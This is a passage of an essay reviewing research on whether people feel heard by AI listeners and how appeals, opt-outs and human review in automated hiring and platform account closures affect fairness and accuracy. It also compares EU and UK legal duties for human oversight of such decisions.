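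Most of these situations were imaginary, but in the last study 148 people described six situations from their own lives and received real replies to one or two of them. The AI's replies scored 0.26 points higher than the human ones. People saw an AI's reply only to situations where they had asked for one, so they may have saved the most painful ones for a human. The human was again a stranger, and a friend or a trusted manager might have done better. Wenger and colleagues also asked only about positive reactions, so they would have missed the kind of unease that Yin and colleagues found.

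It is too early to say that the penalty for AI is fading. When replies were labeled truthfully, the AI roughly tied with humans in 2024 and came out slightly ahead in 2026, but the 2026 study, by Wenger and colleagues, used a newer model and let people choose. Critics of AI empathy have argued that a caring message is valuable because a person put effort into it. In these studies, however, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. They may have been judging how thorough the text looked.

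People seeking comfort mostly chose a human, while the job applicants mostly chose the AI. An applicant wants an early appointment and relevant questions, and may not mind whether the interviewer cares about her. Someone whose account is about to be closed probably wants both a quick hearing and some sign that she matters, so we can't infer from either result which listener she would choose.

### Whether people speak up to a machine

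People must be willing to speak to a program before they can feel heard by it. Organisational researchers use "voice" to mean volunteering ideas and concerns at work, which is broader than stating one's case before a decision. Employees often keep quiet because a manager may take a suggestion as a challenge or see them as complainers. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues argue that speaking up to an algorithm should feel safer because it cannot lose face and does not care about employees' motives.

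Their three vignette experiments support this in part. People said they would be more willing to speak up to an algorithmic leader than to a human one when the work was cognitive, but not when it was emotional. According to the statistical analysis, participants were more willing to speak because they considered the algorithm fairer and felt safer with it. Wang and colleagues had predicted the difference between tasks because they expected people to see little use in telling an algorithm about emotional matters. If they are right, people need to feel safe and also to think that the listener can do something with what they say.

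People can easily be frank when the boss is imaginary. In a real company, the program keeps a record that a manager can read, as recruiters did with the job interviews, and employees may decide that it is monitoring them. Talking to a machine gives them little protection if someone who would take offence can read everything they said.

In *Voice in the algorithmic era*, Liang, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 260 gig workers managed by an algorithm and interviewed 22. Workers who felt that the app guided, tracked and restricted them more closely reported speaking up more, apparently because they also considered the algorithm fairer. One might instead expect close control to silence people. Liang and colleagues suggest that clear rules and regular feedback make an app seem fair, and that people who feel fairly treated want to help improve it.

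A survey cannot show that control caused workers to speak up. Those who liked the platform may have described its rules, its fairness and their own contributions equally favourably, and those who had given up on it had probably left. The link between fairness and speaking up also depended on whether the platform adopted workers' suggestions, so influence matters here too. Liang and colleagues add that platforms often restrict feedback to standard forms, and that workers turn to group chats or log off together in protest. A company may therefore see few complaints in its app and wrongly conclude that couriers have none.

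People can benefit from talking to a machine even if nobody acts on what they say. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) cites research in which people felt better after disclosing their emotions in a 25-minute conversation, whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI. An employer could exploit this by offering a sympathetic chatbot instead of improving working conditions.

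Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, propose a field experiment that would separate these benefits. They plan to assign about 2,000 consultants at a global firm to a weekly conversation with an AI, to a human coach supported by surveys, or to neither, then count the improvements the firm makes in response and measure how the consultants feel. They expect that the AI may collect more useful suggestions but leave people feeling less heard. However, the AI would hold a conversation, while the human coach would rely partly on a survey with two comment boxes. If the AI gathers more ideas, the conversational format may be the reason, rather than the use of AI.

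### Dividing the listening between a program and a manager

A delivery platform could have a program take the courier's explanation and a manager decide whether she keeps her account. She could give her side at any hour, the program could ask follow-up questions, and she might admit things to it that she would hide from her boss. But the recruiters' behaviour suggests that managers may give less weight to an explanation they did not hear themselves. The platform could check for this by having managers conduct a random selection of the conversations and comparing how often couriers with good explanations keep their accounts in each group.

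The manager would also have to answer her, and an AI could draft the message. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* suggests that she would give him little credit for it. Participants rated medical advice as less empathic and less reliable when the label named an AI as the author than when it named a human, and they rated it no better when the label named both than when it named the AI alone. In the experiments on judges, by contrast, even a minimal human review closed the fairness gap. A manager who signs off on a program's work may make a decision seem fair, but the courier may still think that nobody cared enough to write to her.

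Hiding the AI's part would be dishonest. It might tempt platforms, since people felt most heard when they mistook the AI's words for a human's, but it may work less well as people grow suspicious. Wenger and colleagues note that, in research by Rubin and colleagues, replies labelled as human seemed less empathetic the more people believed an AI had edited them. A few sentences about the restaurant that kept her waiting, clearly written by the manager himself, would be harder to mistake for a program's work.

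## Appeal, opt-out and human decision in AI hiring

An employer that uses software to screen job applications can have a person make the final decision, let applicants ask for a human assessor from the start (an opt-out), or have a person review a rejection (an appeal). Applicants might want these safeguards because software makes mistakes, or because they think nobody should be rejected by a program without recourse, even if the program is right. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tried to separate the two motives in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. The job seekers valued an appeal as much when the system rarely made mistakes as when it often did, and they cared most about having a human decide.

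### Eight choices between two hiring systems

Earlier studies could not separate these motives because they did not specify how well each system worked. Lavanchy and colleagues asked people to imagine applying for a job and rate the fairness of the résumé screening. Participants rated it 7.95 out of 10 if the hiring manager did it, 4.97 if an algorithm assisted the manager and 3.79 if the algorithm did it alone. Some may have rated the algorithm lower only because they expected it to overlook more good candidates, just as doubts about accuracy seemed to lower the ratings of AI judges.

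Wang and colleagues used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once and the researchers set each feature at random. Every participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and said which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The descriptions covered six features:

- who decided: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who had passed the AI's screening, or a human who received the AI's suggestions
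- the share of qualified applicants that the system wrongly rejected: 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether applicants received a meaningful explanation
- whether they could have a human evaluation from the start
- whether a human would review a rejection
- whether an independent auditor checked the system for bias

A computer drew each feature separately at random, so systems with an appeal had, on average, the same error rates and the same mix of decision-makers as systems without one. If participants chose systems with an appeal more often, the option to appeal must have been the reason. The same comparison works for the other five features, so one experiment can measure the effect of all six.

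In one pair of hiring systems, System A's AI decided alone, gave no explanation and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, the AI made suggestions and a human decided. System B explained its decisions but wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants. Both systems offered an opt-out and an appeal, and neither had an audit.

### Who decides and how often the system is wrong

The table shows how much each feature changed the share of systems that participants chose, in percentage points.

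| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of 10% instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| Appeal | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 |
| Explanation | +12.8 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 |

If these effects add up, System B gains 28.7 points for the human and 12.8 for the explanation, and loses 28.5 for its errors. Participants would then choose it about 63% of the time, even though it turns away three times as many qualified people.

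Most participants (77%) chose systems with a human more often than systems in which the AI decided alone, though eight choices per person make this a rough count. An average effect would not show how many people share the preference, since a few people with strong views can produce the same average as many with mild ones. Unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to explain the preference, because the three-quarters of participants who said that an AI had evaluated them before favoured a human about as much as the others did.

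Participants gave the AI that screened applications first almost 90% of the credit they gave the AI that only made suggestions. But no human sees the applications that a screening AI rejects, so those applicants are no better off than if the AI had decided alone. Both descriptions included the words "human decides", and many participants may not have thought beyond those words. An employer could therefore truthfully advertise that humans make its hiring decisions even if software rejects most applicants.

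The bias audit appealed least to participants. An audit can show that a system treats women or older applicants worse, but it gives a rejected applicant no recourse in her own case. New York City's law on hiring software requires an audit and a notice explaining how to request an alternative process, but according to Wang and colleagues, the rules do not require employers to provide one. Employers can therefore decide whether to offer an opt-out, which participants preferred to the audit.

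### Appeal as voice, opt-out as exit

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave (exit) or complain (voice). Wang and colleagues treat the opt-out as exit and the appeal as voice. The opt-out is a limited exit because the applicant leaves the automated process but still applies to the same employer. The appeal is also limited as voice, since the description promised a second review but did not say that the applicant could add anything to her application.

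Participants valued the appeal slightly more than the opt-out. This preference is reasonable even for an applicant who cares only about getting the job. Opting out replaces the AI's evaluation with a human one of unknown accuracy, while a right of appeal lets applicants wait for the AI's decision and turn to a human only if the AI rejects them.

Wang and colleagues expected the appeal and the opt-out to be worth more when a human already made the decision, because a complaint is more useful if someone can act on it. The appeal was worth 2.5 percentage points more in that case, but when they measured changes in odds instead, chance alone would have produced a difference this large about 31% of the time. The opt-out was worth the same whoever decided. An employer that already uses human decision-makers would therefore gain about as much from adding an appeal as one that leaves decisions to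 software.

### Whether appeals gain value as errors rise

The instrumental account of voice suggests that applicants want an appeal only to correct mistakes. If so, they should want it more when there are more mistakes. On the simplest version, an appeal should be worth three times as much at an error rate of 30% as at 10%, because three times as many qualified applicants would need it. The appeal added 15.0 points at 10%, so it should have added about 45 at 30%. If applicants instead value an appeal as a sign of respect, the error rate should make little difference.

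An experiment that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues therefore decided to treat a change of less than five points in either direction (0.05 on the probability scale) as negligible. They would call a feature's value stable only if the whole range of plausible changes, a 90% confidence interval, fell within that bound.

| Feature | Change in its effect when errors rise from 10% to 30% | Plausible range | Within the bound? |
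|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

Five points is a loose bound for the bias audit, whose whole effect was 6.8 points. The result for the appeal is much stronger and would have met a bound of three points. The appeal added 15 points at an error rate of 10%. Even if the true change were 2.2 points, the top of the plausible range, a benefit that grew in proportion to errors could account for only about one of those 15 points.

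Human involvement missed the bound because it was worth less at the highest error rate, whereas the error-correction idea predicts that it would be worth more. It was worth 28.5 points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. This drop also depends on the scale, since it was no longer statistically significant when Wang and colleagues measured odds, and they do not conclude that people care less about a human when a system is poor. Such a reaction would be understandable, though, because the error rate described the whole hiring system, and a human who decides in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants has evidently not prevented those mistakes.

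### Why the value of an appeal might stay the same

Wang and colleagues say their results are consistent with applicants valuing procedure partly for its own sake. But they did not measure whether participants saw an appeal as a sign of respect, and other motives could produce the same result.

Participants may have trusted appeals less in systems that made more mistakes, because an employer that tolerates bad software may also run a careless review. This distrust could cancel out the greater need for an appeal. Participants may also have thought that a system with an appeal made fewer mistakes than described. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. It was also unclear whether the error rate counted rejections before or after appeals. Anyone who took 30% as the rate after appeals would have assumed that the appeals had already corrected what they could.

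People may also want protection from a mistake without thinking about how likely it is. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. When participants discussed systems that were right 95% of the time, several worried about being among the other 5%, and one compared the risk to playing poker. An applicant who pictures herself as the one wrongly rejected will want an appeal whatever the error rate. She wants it to correct a mistake, but in the experiment she would make the same choices as someone who wanted respect.

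Applicants may also care less about accuracy than about getting the job. An appeal gives every rejected applicant a second chance, including those who were not qualified, so a self-interested applicant would want one largely regardless of the error rate. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argue that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire to control their own lives had a stronger preference for human review. The hiring experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that people want appeals only to correct errors than against the broader idea that they want them to get a better result.

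Finally, participants may have just counted the attractive features of each system. They had to compare six rows of information eight times, and counting is much easier than working out how the features affect each other. Someone who did this would value an appeal equally at every error rate, whatever their reason for wanting one. Two other results suggest that many participants did this. The option of a human evaluation should matter less when a human will evaluate the applicant anyway, but participants valued it just as much. They also slightly preferred an AI that made suggestions to one that screened applications first, but this preference did not grow as errors increased, even though only the system with suggestions lets a human accept a good application that the AI would reject.

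Telling participants how often appeals succeed would help to separate these explanations. If almost none succeed, people who want an appeal because it might change the outcome should lose interest. People who want it as a sign of respect should lose less interest, unless they consider a hopeless appeal an insult. Including a system that never wrongly rejects anyone would also help, because even the lowest error rate in the experiment, 10%, left some mistakes to correct.

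### Rejected borrowers and the speed of a review

People may care less about having a human reviewer than about getting a quick and suitable review. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues studied how people in the position of rejected borrowers judged different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports that when these people had to make trade-offs, they put the type of review and its speed ahead of who conducted it.

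This does not contradict the job seekers' preference for a human, because that preference concerned the original decision. Every appeal in the hiring experiment went to a human, so the experiment cannot show who should conduct the review. Some of the 15.6 points may be due to having a review at all, whether by a person or a machine.

Yurrita and colleagues told 267 people about Kim, whose loan application had been rejected by a bank's algorithm. In some versions of the story, Kim could not appeal. In others, Kim could object and send more information to the same algorithm, or ask a human who had not been involved to make a new decision from the original information. Participants judged the procedure fairer when Kim could appeal, and about equally fair with either kind of appeal.

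They still did not think Kim had much of a say. The table gives their average answers on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Kim's options | Kim had a voice in the process | Kim had influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Objection and new information, same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by another human | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The appeals had by far their largest effect on a different question, whether the decision could be corrected. That is close to asking whether Kim could appeal, so part of the rise in rated fairness was built into the questionnaire. When participants could suggest improvements in their own words, 47 wanted people in Kim's position to be able to discuss the decision with a human. A form that triggers a second review may make a procedure look correctable, but it does not seem to make people feel heard. The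 borrowers in *What's the Appeal?* did say that sending new information gave them a voice, perhaps because they compared several kinds of review, whereas Yurrita's participants each saw one.

Yurrita and colleagues also tested human oversight of the original decision and found that it didn't affect how fair the procedure seemed. Their data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Participants even considered the process slightly less consistent and more biased when a human was involved. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because their participants had to choose between systems, and because the descriptions said who decided rather than who supervised. The second reason seems important. Kim's bank called in an employee only when the algorithm was unsure, so the algorithm decided most cases alone. People seem to give little credit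 to human involvement unless the human has the final say.

### Appeals that people can use

The appeals in the hiring experiment took no time or effort, and participants could add one to a system without giving up anything else. A real applicant may wait weeks for a review, and by then the employer may have filled the post. The borrowers' concern about speed suggests that an appeal this slow would be worth much less than 15.6 points.

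Many people with a right of appeal do not use it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Sarah Myers West of people whose posts online platforms had removed. Of those who answered, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others expected no reply. Some who did appeal said the platform had told them they could but not how.

An applicant also needs to know why the employer rejected her. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said an American participant in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops. But in Kim's case, the option to appeal raised fairness ratings equally whether or not the bank explained its decision. Onlookers may approve of an appeal without considering whether anyone could argue it well, so an employer cannot rely on their ratings to judge whether its appeals work.

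*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined policy submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. The submissions stressed human review, but few considered whether procedures designed to catch human errors and biases would also catch an algorithm's. A reviewer who reads one file at a time may notice that the software misread a date, but not that it marks down everyone with a career gap.

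Employers would also learn little from counting applications. On five-point scales, the job seekers' average rating was 3.24 for their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, but 2.85 for the employers' right to decide this way. About 8% intended to apply even though they doubted that right. The job seekers also had to choose between two hypothetical systems and could not reject both, so the experiment does not show how many would really avoid an employer that offered no appeal.

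Applicants who dislike one employer's system can usually apply to another. A participant in one of the German workshops pointed out that this would not help if every employer used the same AI. A courier who depends on one platform has no such alternative, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people in her position would value an appeal in the same way. She would probably care more about whether the appeal worked. The platform could tell her how many closed accounts it had reopened on appeal and how long reviews took, information the job seekers never had.

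## Human review of automated decisions: acceptance, accuracy and the law

Employers and lawmakers often expect human review to make automated decisions both more acceptable and more accurate. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that these aims can conflict. When people could change a machine's recommendation, they used the machine more often, but their final answers were slightly less accurate.

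### Guessing a student's maths score

In autumn 2021, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict the percentile of 20 American high-school students in a national maths test, meaning the percentage of test-takers who scored lower. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college. Before each set of five students, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova told them that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected estimates that differed by at most two percentiles between the sources.

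For 108 participants, the estimate they received became their prediction. The other 184 could change the estimate first. One prediction, drawn at random, earned up to 15 Swiss francs depending on its accuracy.

| | Could not change the estimate | Could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error (percentiles) | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in the predictions (0–100) | 41 | 48 |

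Participants who could change the estimates were more confident in less accurate predictions. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1% of the time for choices and about 4% of the time for error. Sele and Chugunova seem to have treated each participant's repeated answers as coming from different people, so these percentages are probably too low and both results less certain than they appear.

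The participants changed 63% of the estimates, but they changed the least accurate ones less often and by less. When an estimate was wrong by 26 percentiles or more, they changed it 60% of the time, compared with 64% for smaller errors, and moved it by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

The design made that failure likely, because participants saw only the facts the model had used. The model makes a large error when a student with a discouraging profile does very well, and a human could not have foreseen that from the profile either. A manager who can phone the restaurant that kept a courier waiting has a much better chance of spotting a mistake. But many real systems use more data than a reviewer could take in, and Sele and Chugunova expect this to make human corrections worse.

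### When more use makes up for less accuracy

Greater use of the model brought no benefit in this experiment, because the human estimates were just as good. Outside the laboratory, people who reject a model may fall back on something worse. The average error is then:

average error = share using the model × error with it + share not using it × error without it

If people who reject the model are wrong by 30 percentiles, the average error is 21.7 when nobody can change the model's estimates (0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34 × 30) and 21.2 when people can (0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27 × 30), so allowing changes reduces the error. If people who reject the model are wrong by only 20 percentiles, the averages are 18.3 without changes and 18.5 with them, so it is better not to allow changes. The two arrangements have the same average error when people who reject the model are wrong by 23.7 percentiles, about six more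 than the model alone.

The break-even point would be much lower if people were more reluctant to use the model. If only 20% would use a model they cannot overrule but 60% would use one they can, allowing changes would give better results overall once people without the model did about one percentile worse than the model. Most of the Swiss participants were willing to use the model even if they could not overrule it, so allowing changes could not increase use by much.

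This calculation is about the people who decide whether to use a tool, such as a platform's managers, not the couriers who have to live with the result.

### Investment advice with and without a banker

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) studied people who received human-reviewed AI advice at a large German savings bank in autumn 2021. The researchers trained an AI to predict which personal loans borrowers would fail to repay. They asked 27 bankers to assess a selection of loans, showed them the AI's risk rating and let them revise their advice. In 70% of cases, the bankers' final advice on whether to invest matched the AI's. Their advice was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

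Yang and colleagues then gave customers €100 for each of ten loans and asked them, before and after they received advice, whether they would invest it. At least one customer in ten would receive the proceeds of one decision. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and a second that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group read only about the banker, who had also used the AI.

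Among the 130 customers in the analysis, final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The advice differed for six of the ten loans. On the other four, where it was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from the banker and the AI, and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both, so customers do not seem to have particularly valued the combination of human and machine.

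In 2024, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison online, using identical advice and telling participants that both sources were 70% accurate. The difference among the 87 people they analysed was smaller, about 7 percentage points. Before seeing the 70% figure, participants had expected a banker to be right less often than that, so faith in the banker's skill is unlikely to explain the difference. Yang and colleagues attribute it to emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on someone. Their analysis supports this only for people who were unsure of their own decisions, and it rests on a few questions put to a small group.

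The extra trust helped the bank's customers because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Customers could only invest or not, so they decided correctly when they followed good advice or ignored bad advice. If 15.5 more decisions in every hundred follow advice of this quality, about 11 become right and 5 become wrong, a net gain of six right decisions. If only three recommendations in ten had been right, the same increase in trust would have led to a net loss of six. Yang and colleagues also warn that having a human in the loop may lead people to rely too much on poor advice.

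### How much human involvement makes a decision seem fair

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied how much of the work an official left to an algorithm. They asked 1,598 Americans to rate the procedure in three invented cases: police deciding where to search people for weapons, a school choosing its pupils, and an immigration service deciding where refugees should live. Each participant was given one division of work, which stayed the same across all three cases. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

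| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.9 |
| A human who always does a separate analysis as well | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.0 |
| The algorithm, which nobody can overrule | 4.64 | 4.8 |

Participants preferred an official who used the algorithm and also studied every case. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that this saves no work. Having the official analyse only some cases does save work, and it scored about as well as a human without an algorithm. These occasional checks closed four-fifths of the gap between the algorithm alone and the human alone.

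Chugunova and Sele asked in 2020 whether nominal human involvement would be enough to remove people's reluctance. Very little involvement seems to raise onlookers' fairness ratings considerably, as it did in the later experiments on AI judges. But even the official who usually relied on the algorithm could overrule it. None of these versions had a reviewer who read the file but could not change the result, so they do not show how people would rate a reviewer they knew to be powerless.

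Expected accuracy explained much of the preference for an official who does both over a human without an algorithm, but not the dislike of the algorithm deciding alone. Participants seem to have assumed that a second analysis by a person improves a decision, but it did not do so with the maths scores.

Fairness ratings also depended on the alternative to the algorithm. In the school case, participants rated the human 0.45 points fairer than the algorithm, but in the police case they rated the two almost equally (4.51 and 4.50). The differences in this study are small, and participants had nothing to gain or lose from the decisions. A courier who could lose her account might care more about whether a person had read her file.

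### What the law gives the person affected

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

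Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the restriction but keeps similar safeguards. It lets organisations make most serious decisions by machine alone, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, so a person's signature alone should not remove these safeguards.

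Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and dismissal, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Neither article gives them a right to be heard. The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

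The Platform Work Directive has the most detailed rules, and they fit the courier's case best. The official text on EUR-Lex requires a human to decide whether to close her account, with no exception for consent. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person she can discuss the facts with. If she asks for a review, it must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The directive also forbids platforms to punish workers for complaining and requires them to give workers a private way to contact each other, which the underpaid workers in the Minecraft experiment lacked.

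Most couriers cannot rely on these rights yet, because a directive binds companies only through national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for implementing it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans by then. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the implementation to weaken existing labour laws. Unlike the directive, the GDPR applies directly in every member state.

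### Comparing the duties with the evidence

The effect of a right to be heard depends on who listens, when they listen, what power they have and what reply they give, and the laws differ on all four.

| Law | Who listens | When | Power over the result | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A human at the organisation | Not specified | To intervene; no detailed standard | Article 22 requires none |
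| UK Act of 2025 | A human at the organisation | Not specified | To intervene; no detailed standard | Information about the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | Nobody | No hearing | Overseer can reverse the output | Explanation on request |
| Platform Work Directive | Contact person | After the decision | Oversight staff can overrule the system | Reasons at once; reply to a review within two weeks |

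The directive does not require the person who listens to a worker to have the power to change the decision. Oversight staff need the authority to overrule automated decisions, but the contact person needs only enough authority to discuss and clarify what happened. A platform could therefore comply by hiring staff who can explain account closures but cannot reopen accounts. The courier's explanation may also lose influence when a contact person passes it on, as the AI's interviews did with recruiters. Letting the contact person reopen accounts would deal with both problems.

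None of these laws guarantees the courier a hearing before her account closes. The directive leaves in place national dismissal procedures, some of which may give employees an earlier hearing, but many couriers are freelancers. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. After the decision, a reviewer also has to admit a mistake in order to reverse it. A platform could go beyond the law and ask for the courier's explanation a few days before it acts, unless waiting would endanger someone.

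The directive's rules on the reply closely match the evidence. Individual reasons helped automated decisions most in Henning and Langenbach's letters, and requiring a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" reply should rule out empty references to regulations. But two weeks is a long wait for someone who has lost her income, and the rejected borrowers in earlier research cared more about speed than about who did the review.

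The evidence is weaker for the duty to give reviewers the power to overrule a machine. The Swiss participants had unlimited authority to do so and made the predictions worse, although legislators assume that reviewers with this authority will correct the machine's mistakes. Reviewers may correct more mistakes when the person affected has a right to be heard, because that person can supply facts the machine lacked. For example, a program's data may show only that a courier was late 11 times. If she can show that one restaurant caused eight of those delays, her manager has new evidence to consider. No experiment described here tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving some reviewers the file alone and others the file with the person's explanation, then comparing how many wrong decisions each group corrected.

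### Designing a review that finds mistakes

A reviewer can also have full authority and hardly use it. Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. They see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The officials may still be reviewing cases carefully, since the program may be right about the many prisoners it considers low-risk. But they never have to form their own opinion, and the paper suggests that the program's answer anchors their judgment.

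In Yang and colleagues' bank study, by contrast, the bankers recorded their own assessment before they saw the AI's. The researchers showed them the AI's risk rating but withheld its recommendation on whether to invest, so that they would have to think. The bankers departed from the AI in 30% of cases without a clear loss of accuracy. They were also experienced professionals with money at stake, so the order of the steps may not be the reason they did better than the Swiss students. Recording an assessment first is still an easy precaution. A manager could read the courier's explanation and note what he would do before he opens the program's proposal.

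Reviewers also need enough time for each case. A manager who approves 200 proposed dismissals in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each, too little to read a file, let alone phone a restaurant. The directive requires platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight, and it protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. They need that protection because a reviewer who reopens many accounts costs the platform money and may look like a poor employee.

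Companies often count how many decisions reviewers change, but this figure shows little about the quality of the reviews. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed dismissals of couriers are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 60. One picks them at random, so she saves about 6 couriers who deserved to stay and 54 who did not. The other investigates the explanations and saves 45 who deserved to stay and 15 who did not. Both reviewers changed 6% of the decisions. To compare their accuracy, a company could have a second team examine a random sample of the cases in depth, or add some files with known errors and see how many each reviewer finds.

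It may also be better to review fewer cases, but more thoroughly. A platform could send a manager only the cases in which the courier disputes the facts or the program's confidence is low. This saves time, but the manager would miss high-confidence mistakes about couriers who don't complain, so the manager should also get a random sample of undisputed cases. Selective review may look worse from outside. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, calling in an employee only for uncertain cases did not improve perceived fairness, though it might well have improved the decisions.

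### When a powerless reviewer makes a bad decision acceptable

A company can make automated decisions more acceptable by adding a human reviewer who changes none of them. Suppose a delivery company's software wrongly dismisses 100 couriers, a fifth of them would contest a decision made by software alone, and everyone who contests gets the account back. Twenty couriers then return to work. If a manager signs each dismissal without reading it, and the signature makes the decision seem fairer so that only a tenth contest it, ten return and ten more stay wrongly dismissed. The company would see only that complaints had halved. These figures are invented, and studies of fairness ratings have not shown that higher ratings reduce complaints by this much, but an effect in this direction is plausible.

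The frustration effect limits this deception only when people can discover that the reviewer had no power. An individual courier cannot easily tell whether a manager considered and rejected her explanation or never read it, unless the platform publishes how many accounts its reviewers reopen.

Defenders of human oversight can answer that it has purposes other than accuracy. Sele and Chugunova list accountability, human agency and legal protection alongside quality control. Their participants, though friendly to technology, wanted a human to monitor important algorithmic decisions almost always (75 on a scale from 0 to 100). The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI signed by many people and organisations, holds that a person should make the final decision wherever it affects somebody's life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit, and that this decision should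 be "free and informed". A 72-second decision by a manager with a quota is neither, so the declaration does not justify review in which the manager merely signs off.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach argue on more practical grounds that room for human discretion may be a condition of public support. Authorities depend on people's willingness to comply, which research links to perceived fairness, and full automation may lose that support even if the machine makes good decisions. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it gives no reason to make their review thorough, since in the same study occasional human checks earned nearly as much support as a human doing all the work.

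The computer scientist Reuben Binns makes an argument for human review that does require the review to be thorough. He defends human judgement as a means to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. A program that closes accounts after ten late deliveries treats the courier as one of a group, and somebody has to be able to notice if she differs from that group. Critics can reply that people generalise too, often from worse evidence, and that a language model can now read her explanation as well. These points weaken the claim that only a human could notice, but they do not help a platform whose program does not collect the explanation and whose manager has no time to read it.

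Accountability raises a similar difficulty. A named manager gives the courier someone to complain to and a court someone to question. But if he cannot reopen her account, he takes the blame for a decision he did not make, while the executives who set the ten-delivery limit and his caseload avoid it.
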